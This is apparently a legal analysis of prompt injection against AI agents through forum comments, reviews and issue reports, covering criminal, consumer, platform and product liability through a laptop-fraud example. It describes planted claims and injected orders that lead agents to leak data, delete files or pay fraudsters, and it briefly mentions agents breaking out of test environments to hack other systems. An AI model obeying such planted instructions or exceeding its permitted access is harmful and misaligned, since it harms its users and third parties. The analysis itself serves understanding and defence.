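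Nofollow could still keep spam links from affecting search results even if it failed to keep comment sections clean. Google (2019) later added a separate label for links in user-generated content and began treating both labels as hints instead of commands, though it expected to keep ignoring most such links when ranking pages. The aim with agents is likewise to protect the people who rely on their results, even if malicious posts remain on the forum.

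However, a search engine could ignore a link and still show people the comment around it. An agent needs the comment's words, so a label that makes it ignore them also discards honest advice. A temporary label avoids some of that loss. In 2007, as Willison noted at the time, the blogger Philipp Lenssen suggested removing nofollow from links a few days after they appeared. Site owners could then delete spam first, and honest commenters would still get credit for their links. A forum could likewise label new comments for agents to ignore and remove the label after a few days, provided that someone checked the comments first.

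## The law on the poster and the platform

A forum can delete a planted comment without deciding whether its author broke the law, but a prosecutor or a user who lost money has to show that someone did. Most of the laws they could use are older than AI agents, and no court appears to have ruled on a forum comment, review or issue report that an agent read and acted on. Lawyers therefore have to reason from statutes and from judgments about other things, such as mass emails.

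The closest rulings come from Brazil, where labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to help judges draft decisions. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, describe a petition in which two lawyers hid white text meant to manipulate the tool. Galileu detected and ignored the text, but in May 2026 the court still imposed a fine of R$84,000 (about $16,500), because inserting the command was itself a breach of the lawyers' duty of good faith. A court in Bahia has since punished another lawyer for a similar attempt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). However, these cases involved lawyers, who owe a court special duties, and a Reddit user has no comparable duty to the people whose agents read a thread.

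### Damage to a computer

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its section 1030(a)(5)(A) looks like the best fit for a post that attacks an agent, because the offence doesn't require anyone to break into a computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lists what prosecutors must prove in its model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*. The defendant must have knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command to a computer. That transmission must have impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and the defendant must have caused this impairment intentionally and without authorization. The computer must also be "protected", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet.

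Transmission can be hard to prove. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, questions whether ordinary language on a web page counts as a program, information, code or command. It probably does, because "information" is a broad word. The larger problem is identifying who transmits it, since a commenter sends text to Reddit and a user's agent may fetch it weeks later. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, point out that the innocent user arguably transmits the payload, which would be a reason to limit the commenter's liability.

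However, the offence covers anyone who *causes* a transmission. In the Sixth Circuit's *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), a union urged its members to flood a house builder with emails, so other people sent many of the messages. The union didn't dispute that these were transmissions, and the court did not have to decide the point. A GitHub issue that starts an agent automatically would make a stronger case than a forum comment, because no user has to ask a question first.

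A post addressed to AI agents is good evidence that its author knew an agent might receive it. The Reddit user who wrote the glue joke did not know an agent might receive the joke.

Many payloads don't satisfy the damage element. In *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use data or a system. The builder's allegation that its inboxes were overloaded met that test. According to several decisions that Albert and colleagues collect, disclosing confidential information usually doesn't count as damage.

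| What the payload makes the agent do | Is it damage under section 1030(a)(5)(A)? |
|---|---|
| Repeat a false claim or recommend a product | Probably not, if it only makes one answer wrong |
| Disclose private data | Usually not, if the data stays intact and available |
| Spend money | Doubtful, because the computer still works normally |
| Produce endless text | Probably, if it slows or blocks a service |
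| Delete files or alter code | Yes |

The seriousness of the harm doesn't determine whether this offence applies. It may cover a payload that makes an agent print random numbers until it stalls, but not one that steals an inbox.

The poster must also intend the damage. The Sixth Circuit requires a conscious purpose of causing it, but not perfect knowledge of the effects. Someone who orders agents to delete files has that purpose, whereas someone who invents praise for a restaurant wants the agent to work well enough to bring in customers.

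Defenders may face more legal risk than promoters. A site owner who traps scrapers in endless text intends to impair them, and the Wikipedia editor who posted a string to stop TomWikiAssist intended to make a system unavailable. The CFAA exempts authorised law enforcement but has no similar exemption for moderators. A prosecution over the string seems very unlikely, but posting it may still fall within the wording of the offence, despite the editor's good reasons.

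The size of the harm affects the penalty and the right to sue. Under *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* of the U.S. Code, a first offence can carry up to ten years in prison if it causes certain harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more protected computers. One popular post could reach ten agents quickly, though many of them might run on the same company's machines. Victims can also sue, but not under the ten-computer rule, so most would have to show a $5,000 loss. Courts disagree about which costs count toward that loss. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that one appeals court took a broad view in 2026.

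### Access through someone else's agent

For stolen data, prosecutors would look to a different CFAA offence, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and obtains information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court likened the test for authorization to whether a gate is up or down. Khanna argues that indirect prompt injection falls outside this offence because nobody passes a closed gate. The attacker writes where anyone may write, and the agent opens an inbox that its user allowed it to open.

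Albert and colleagues also think liability is unlikely here, since it is the user who accesses the system, and does so unknowingly. A court could treat the deceived user as the attacker's instrument, but they call that theory novel. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) takes a broader view of the CFAA, comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, which is illegal. Its argument concerns people who type into a chatbot to get around its restrictions, so it doesn't settle who gains access when a stranger's agent reads a post.

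The most important recent judgment is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, decided on 4 August 2026. Amazon wanted to block the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from its shop. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had accessed them, using the assistant as a tool.

A prosecutor might use that reasoning to argue that an attacker who takes over an agent is the person using the tool at that moment. The judges left a similar argument open by not deciding whether more control over the assistant could make Perplexity the one gaining access. But they also said that courts should resolve real ambiguity in the CFAA against liability, and they limited their ruling to the facts before them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on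 Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online.

The case against an attacker is much easier to make if they later use what the agent gave away. Whoever published the altered version of Cline used a stolen token, which looks like ordinary unauthorised access regardless of how the token leaked.

Researchers such as Khan and Guan have some protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy telling prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes. The department can change that policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

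An attacker might also claim a right to free speech. Albert and colleagues expect courts to take this claim more seriously for a payload in English than for one in a programming language. But they cite a ruling that instructions meant for people to follow mechanically may have no constitutional protection, and an attacker hopes an agent will follow a payload in much the same way.

### Fraud

Charges under the federal wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, avoid most questions about access and damage. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property through a materially false statement, and the use of electronic communications to carry it out. The scheme doesn't have to succeed. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) predicted that prosecutors would add this charge to hacking charges against people who attack AI systems.

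Fraud law fits false claims planted for money. If a seller posts reviews from invented customers saying a fake antivirus program works, and an agent buys it with its user's card, the seller has lied to get the user's money. A defence lawyer could object that the lie deceived only a machine, but the prosecutor could answer that the agent was acting for a person who would have cared whether the reviews were true.

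A bare order to transfer money fits less well, because an order isn't true or false. But many orders also contain a lie, such as a claim that the user has already approved the payment. The money-or-property requirement also excludes some payloads, such as one meant only to make agents praise a politician.

English fraud law already covers false statements made to machines. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The offence also requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, but it doesn't require anyone to believe the representation.

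Broad fraud laws can also apply to people who mean no harm. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers may need to feed an AI system false information to test its limits.

### Computer crime in Britain and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits data theft by prompt injection better than the CFAA does. Section 1 covers a person who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to secure or enable access to data on any computer and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person needn't have a particular computer in mind, so an attacker who posts a payload for any agent that finds it could fall within the wording, perhaps even before an agent reads it. No court appears to have applied the section this way.

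Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or hinder access to data, including acts a person causes indirectly. Recklessness is enough, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the poster wanted the damage. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) involved about five million emails sent to a former employer. The High Court held that someone who runs an email system consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt it. One could similarly argue that people who let their agents read forums consent to receiving comments, but not to comments that tell the agents to delete their files.

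The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise illegal access, system interference and data interference, among other conduct. Illegal access involves infringing a security measure, which creates the same difficulty as the gate in Van Buren, since a payload may get an agent to use access it already has. System interference requires serious disruption, and data interference covers acts such as deleting or altering data. These offences fit an order to wipe a disk well but don't fit a fake review of a kettle. National laws can go further than the directive, so whether a post is criminal may differ between, say, France and Poland.

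### Fake reviews

Consumer law avoids the technical problems because it concerns whether a business misled people, not how a computer processed the text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) to deal with fake reviews in general. The rule doesn't depend on whether the author was writing for people or agents.

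A business breaks the rule if it writes, creates or sells a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. The bakery owner would break it by posing as a happy customer, but not by posting accurate information under the bakery's name. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) sets out the rule in full and gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

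The ban on writing fake reviews also covers reviews of competitors, so it would apply to a bakery owner who invents a case of food poisoning at a rival bakery. The ban on *buying* fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business, but a separate provision forbids any business to pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The owner therefore can't avoid the rule simply by paying someone else to attack the rival.

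The rule doesn't cover every planted claim. It counts something as a consumer review only if it appears on a site at least partly dedicated to reviews, so a comment in an ordinary Reddit thread may not qualify. A promotional comment there could instead be a "testimonial", which isn't limited to review sites. But that definition depends on what consumers are likely to believe, so it fits poorly with hidden text that only agents read. The ban on fake reviews applies only to businesses, so it doesn't cover a prankster with nothing to sell.

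The rule also forbids buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as likes and comments, if the parties should know they are fake and they could be used to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. This could cover some bought upvotes.

Private citizens can't sue under the rule, according to the National Law Review. A diving centre that loses customers because of a rival's false safety warnings could instead sue the rival for defamation or under the Lanham Act, the federal law against false advertising. It would first have to find out who wrote the warnings, and anonymous posters may be hard to trace.

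Since 2022, national rules based on the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive have also banned businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake ones. The FTC rule has no such duty, and the FTC tells retailers that they aren't liable under it for fake reviews that they only host and didn't write or buy.

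### Section 230

US law protects platforms even more broadly through section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. Courts can't treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user's agent buys a fake antivirus program because of a Reddit comment, the user can sue whoever wrote the comment, but a claim that Reddit should have deleted it would almost certainly fail.

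A warning doesn't usually end a platform's immunity. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the platform kept its immunity even after a victim had complained about the posts. A moderator who recognises a payload and leaves it up may be acting badly, but this alone wouldn't make the platform liable.

Section 230 immunity has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims. Because of the criminal exception, the immunity wouldn't protect a platform that joined a wire fraud. But a private victim can't use that exception to get around the immunity by suing under a criminal statute, as the Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). A platform also loses the immunity for unlawful content that it helps to create or develop. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Roommates.com* (2008) to a housing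 site that required users to answer discriminatory questions.

Another part of section 230 protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. That should cover removing an injected instruction, and most honest mistakes about which claims were planted. It may not cover a company that deletes praise for a competitor and describes the deletion as moderation. The Ninth Circuit refused this protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), where one security company accused another of blocking its software to harm competition.

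### Helping the poster

Even without section 230, a victim would have to show that the platform had done something wrong. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how difficult that can be. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, claiming the companies had helped the group by hosting and recommending its posts.

The Supreme Court rejected the claim unanimously. Under ordinary aiding-and-abetting principles, the companies would have been liable only if they had consciously and culpably participated in the attack. Running a service open to everyone, failing to remove the group's posts, and recommending them with the same algorithms used for all other content were not enough. The Court applied similar principles to gun makers in 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*.

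A forum that unknowingly hosts a payload among millions of other posts is even further from the harm than those companies were. The result might differ for a platform that sold promoters better positions in threads, knowing they were planting false claims. *Taamneh* concerned one statute, so it doesn't settle every state-law claim.

### The Digital Services Act

A platform's knowledge matters much more in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service isn't liable for its users' illegal content as long as it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it to keep this exemption. A platform that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national or EU law.

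Hosting services must let anyone report content they consider illegal. A report counts as giving the provider knowledge of the illegal content only if it is precise enough for a diligent provider to recognise the illegality without detailed legal examination. A report quoting an instruction to steal passwords would probably meet that standard, but a report that a reviewer never owned the kettle probably wouldn't, because the platform can't check.

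The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. It has no category for text that misleads machines, so whether a payload is illegal content depends on other laws. A trader's fake review qualifies because consumer law forbids it. An instruction to delete files may qualify if posting it is a crime or an attempted crime in the relevant country. A request for AI assistants to tweet like a bird is legal, and so is an honest bakery post written partly for agents.

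Platforms can still remove legal posts that break their own rules. They must usually give the user a reason and, unless they are small businesses, a way to complain. They don't have to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which makes it easier to act against companies that post the same planted claim hundreds of times.

The DSA bans general obligations to monitor users' posts, so a government couldn't use it to require a forum to scan everything for prompt injection. A platform that scans voluntarily doesn't lose its liability exemption just for doing so. Narrower orders are possible. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), decided under the older EU rules that the DSA builds on, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of identical or nearly identical copies of an unlawful post. Such orders could be useful against injected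 instructions, which people often copy from templates.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as very large, as it has Wikipedia and YouTube. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to public health, and consider how fake accounts and automated manipulation contribute to those risks. A campaign that plants false supplement advice for agents could come under this duty, but this is only an interpretation, because the DSA's text doesn't mention AI agents as readers.

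### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove it quickly once they know about it, regardless of who reads it. For priority offences, which include fraud, platforms must also take proportionate steps to prevent *individuals* from encountering the content. An agent is not an individual, and its user may never see the post, so it is unclear whether this second duty covers a payload that only agents read.

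Hacking offences are not on the priority list, and the Act leaves most unfair trading to consumer law. It also exempts sites where users can only comment on or review the provider's own content, which would include those of many small shops. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### When the platform's own assistant repeats the post

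Hosting laws distinguish users, who write content, from platforms, which display it. That distinction no longer holds when a shopping site adds an assistant that reads its customers' reviews and answers questions about them. Suppose a fake review says a kettle is safe for camping stoves, and the assistant repeats this to a customer. The site's own software wrote that answer, although the review is still the reviewer's content.

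In the US, the outcome may depend on how much the assistant adds to the review. If it quotes the review and identifies it as one customer's opinion, the site can argue that the answer is like a search result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that section 230 protected Google when it automatically shortened text from another website, even though the shortened version was misleading.

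A newly written recommendation is harder to defend. Section 230 protects a site from liability for information provided by *another* content provider, and anyone partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. The site could argue that the false statement came entirely from the review, but that argument weakens if the assistant turns one review into "customers say", leaves out several complaints or adds its own recommendation.

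Injected instructions weaken it further. If a reviewer includes an instruction for the assistant to offer a refund that doesn't exist, the harmful sentence might not appear in the review, because the site's model writes the answer.

During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 would not protect content an AI system generates, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. Lower courts disagree about whether section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations, which involve no new text. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that these recommendations can be a platform's own speech, while the Second Circuit had treated them as ordinary publishing in *Force v. Facebook*. If a platform can be responsible for choosing which video to show, it will find it harder to deny responsibility for text its AI assistant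 wrote.

The FTC rule raises a similar question because it defines hosting as providing the means for consumers to see or hear reviews that other consumers submitted. A page of reviews fits that definition, but an assistant's summary may not. Even if it doesn't, the retailer wouldn't automatically be liable. The FTC would have to show, for example, that the summary spread a false testimonial about the retailer's own business or products, and that the retailer knew or should have known the testimonial was false.

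In the EU, the DSA's hosting exemption covers information that a platform stores at the request of the user who provided it. The review fits this description much better than the assistant's answer. The Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose the older version of the exemption by taking an active role, such as helping sellers promote their offers. An assistant that recommends a kettle looks more active than a page that lists reviews by date.

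In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted on X about the campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The case didn't involve a planted review, but a shop that argued its assistant had only read the reviews would have to explain why the assistant's answers should be treated differently.

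## The law on the agent's developer, operator and user

A victim who wins a lawsuit against the author of a fake review is unlikely to collect much if nobody can find that person. Opening an anonymous account is easy, and in the United States Section 230 usually protects the site that hosted the review. Victims may therefore seek compensation from the developer that built the agent and the operator that deployed it in a service. If neither has to pay, the user bears the loss unless a bank or card company refunds it.

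The Trump administration is counting on lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But few precedents show who pays when an agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

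To see how the rules fit together, suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a refurbished laptop for up to $450. The agent reads a forum review praising an online shop. The reviewer poses as a customer but runs the shop, which has no laptops. The agent pays the shop $400, and nothing arrives.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the user must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

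$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose confirming a purchase from an unfamiliar shop takes five cents' worth of the user's time. With $400 at stake, the agent should ask if doing so prevents fraud in more than one of every 8,000 such purchases. But if shoppers refused only 13.6% of fraudulent purchases, the rate at which people refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's Claude Code test, asking would be justified only if more than about one purchase in 1,100 were fraudulent.

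The fraudster's involvement doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant can still be liable for a stranger's crime if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer who builds an agent to read forums and spend money can foresee that people will lie to it.

A bigger obstacle is that many American courts refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money, with no injury or damage to property. There are exceptions, but they may well not cover the laptop buyer. A user who became ill because an agent repeated a false supplement dose would not have this problem.

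### Whether a known weakness is a defect

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim can't prove negligence. US courts have not settled whether an agent is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but only where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

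An agent that repeats a false claim about a supplement resembles the encyclopedia, but one that pays a stranger because of an instruction in a comment looks more like a machine with a design flaw.

Many American courts test for a design defect by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A victim of prompt injection therefore doesn't need to find a design that stops every attack, although developers could argue that prompt injection can't be a defect because nobody knows how to prevent it completely. A spending limit might be enough. The instruction that Zendel and colleagues tested against false safety warnings might also be enough, but a court would have to consider whether it would delay true warnings.

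Some courts ask instead whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people know that AI systems make mistakes, but far fewer would expect a shopping agent to follow instructions in a product review.

A developer might also argue that the user accepted the risk. This defence traditionally requires that the user knew about the particular danger and chose to face it. It could apply to a security researcher who turns off every confirmation, but probably not to a shopper who clicked past a notice that agents can make mistakes. Where the user's choice was careless, many states now reduce compensation instead of refusing it. A warning usually doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed the danger out.

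### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) now clearly treats software as a product, exempting only free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left out the day itself, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". Agents on the market before then stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new ones.

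A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, so a security flaw can be a defect. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to argue for prompt injection, so a developer would more likely argue that people are not entitled to expect an agent to resist every attack.

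If a defect and an attacker both contributed to the damage, the attacker's part doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim. The developer may owe less if the victim was also at fault, but it can't limit its liability by contract. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a user who can't find out why an agent acted on a comment.

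The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the laptop buyer. A family could claim if a payload made an agent delete its photos, but not just because the agent revealed them to a stranger. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the rules compensate only natural persons, so a company that lost its code couldn't claim either.

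The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. For now, a French or Polish laptop buyer would have to rely mainly on national law and the contract with the service. EU consumer law requires a digital service to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect, but leaves damages to each country.

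### Bills in Congress

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They were reacting mainly to agents that had attacked computers, not to agents that had been misled by fake reviews. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

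That outline was for the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A hijacked agent's attack on a stranger's server could fit that description, although a developer might object that the attacker intended it. The laptop buyer is the agent's user and so may not count as a third party. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

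Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley disagrees with much of his party on this, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI companies in a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

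An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products. The bill text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal use. Under that definition, both the laptop buyer and the company that runs the shopping service would be deployers. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

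### Answers from a company's chatbot

At least one operator has been held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

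Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada could easily have checked its own policy, whereas a shop whose chatbot repeats a false review can say that it had no way of knowing the review was false. The shop would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care. That would be difficult with the plugins Kaya and colleagues found, which gave customers' reviews the same label as the developer's instructions.

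*Moffatt* also helps with claims for lost money. The tribunal applied the law on negligent misrepresentation, which can compensate customers who lose money by relying on careless information from a business. If the shopping service had told the laptop buyer that the shop was reliable, the buyer could make a similar claim.

### Terms that move the risk

Companies can use contracts to limit what they owe. For example, OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the past year, whichever was higher. Someone with a free account who won a $400 claim could therefore collect only $100. Many companies also require arbitration instead of a lawsuit, and few people would go through that for a few hundred dollars.

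Courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, and consumer law in the EU and Britain gives them more power to do so than most American law does. Business customers have less protection. A developer with enough bargaining power can make an operator indemnify it, which means covering its costs if users sue. A small shop operating an agent could then have to pay for a weakness in the model that it cannot fix.

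The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) for legislators to adopt. The bill would void contracts that make others indemnify the developer of a frontier model. It would also ban liability waivers and forced arbitration.

### Purchases that nobody reviewed

A user usually can't get out of a purchase by saying that the agent made it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person saw what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

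The laptop buyer can still cancel the contract because the seller obtained it by fraud, but cancelling doesn't recover the money from a fraudster who has disappeared. The buyer may not be able to cancel on that ground if the shop is real and an unconnected person planted the praise, since the shop hasn't lied to anyone.

The 1999 act also lets people undo certain mistakes that the other side's system gave them no chance to correct. It covers an individual who orders ten kettles instead of one from an automated shop, but it fits poorly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake.

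The United Nations trade law commission's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals more directly with unexpected actions. Under its rule, a seller can't rely on an action by the buyer's system if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. A seller who planted the instruction would know. But the rule has no effect in a country until that country adopts it.

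### Refunds from banks and card companies

For a loss of $400, a refund is usually far more useful than a lawsuit. Whether the user gets a refund may depend more on the payment method than on what the agent did.

In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised debit card payments and electronic bank transfers, often to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card quickly. But under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to another person, such as a relative, is fully liable if that person spends more than they were allowed to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when a consumer lets an agent make payments.

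The user could answer that the relative in this case is the fraudster, who took control of the agent. The commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card by fraud. However, the laptop seller never had the card, and the agent was making a purchase the user had asked for. The user's case would be much simpler if a payload had made the agent send the card number to a thief, who then used it.

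Buyers who paid by credit card may not need to settle the question. American cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, normally within 60 days of the statement, whether a person or an agent chose the shop. The laptop buyer would probably get the $400 back this way. In Britain, credit card companies share the seller's liability for most purchases between £100 and £30,000.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims of scams involving domestic bank transfers. The rules protect consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, and it is unclear whether the rules apply if the fraudster deceived only the agent.

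### Sites that ban agents

Some sites ban AI agents, and a user who ignores the ban may lose some rights. The closest case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its shop, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to make its assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

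In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a temporary injunction after finding strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in August because it considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the preliminary order and did not decide the case.

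The ruling makes it less likely that ignoring a site's ban on agents is a computer crime, but doing so can still breach the site's terms. The site could close the user's account or sue. The breach wouldn't normally protect the fraudster, who has no rights under those terms. A developer might argue that the user was careless to send an agent to a site that bans them, but a ban meant to protect a shop's business has little to do with the risk of theft. A developer that hides its agent from a site is in a weaker position, because hiding the agent also prevents the site from filtering what it reads.

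The court's reasoning could make it harder for a user to get a refund, because if the user is the one accessing the shop, a bank may say that the user also made the payment. The same opinion might help the user in a claim against Perplexity. A passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes how the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. A company that directs each step of a purchase can't easily argue that it only supplied a tool.

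### The $400 laptop

In the basic version of the laptop case, the review contains a planted claim and no order, and everyone is in the United States.

| Party | Best claim or remedy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | Fraud | Strong, if the user can find the poster |
| Platform | Failure to remove the review | Fails because of Section 230 |
| Developer | Careless or defective design | Weak, because the agent kept to its task and the user lost only money |
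| Operator | Careless recommendation or breach of contract | Possible, depending on what the operator promised and its liability cap |
| User | Refund from the bank or card company | Probable with a credit card, doubtful with a debit card or bank transfer |

The user has a stronger case against the developer if the review contained an injected instruction, such as an order to buy only from that shop. No sensible shopper would obey a stranger's order, whereas a careful person could have believed the fake praise. The user could point to newer agents that resist such orders nearly every time. The rule on lost money would still be an obstacle. The user could also argue more strongly that the payment was unauthorised, though banks could still rely on the comparison with a relative.

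If someone had reported the review to the platform a week earlier, the result in the US would hardly change, because Section 230 immunity applies even after a platform has been warned. In the EU, the platform could lose its hosting exemption if it ignored a clear report. A warning to the operator would matter in both places. A shopping service that knew the shop was fake and let its agent keep buying there would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

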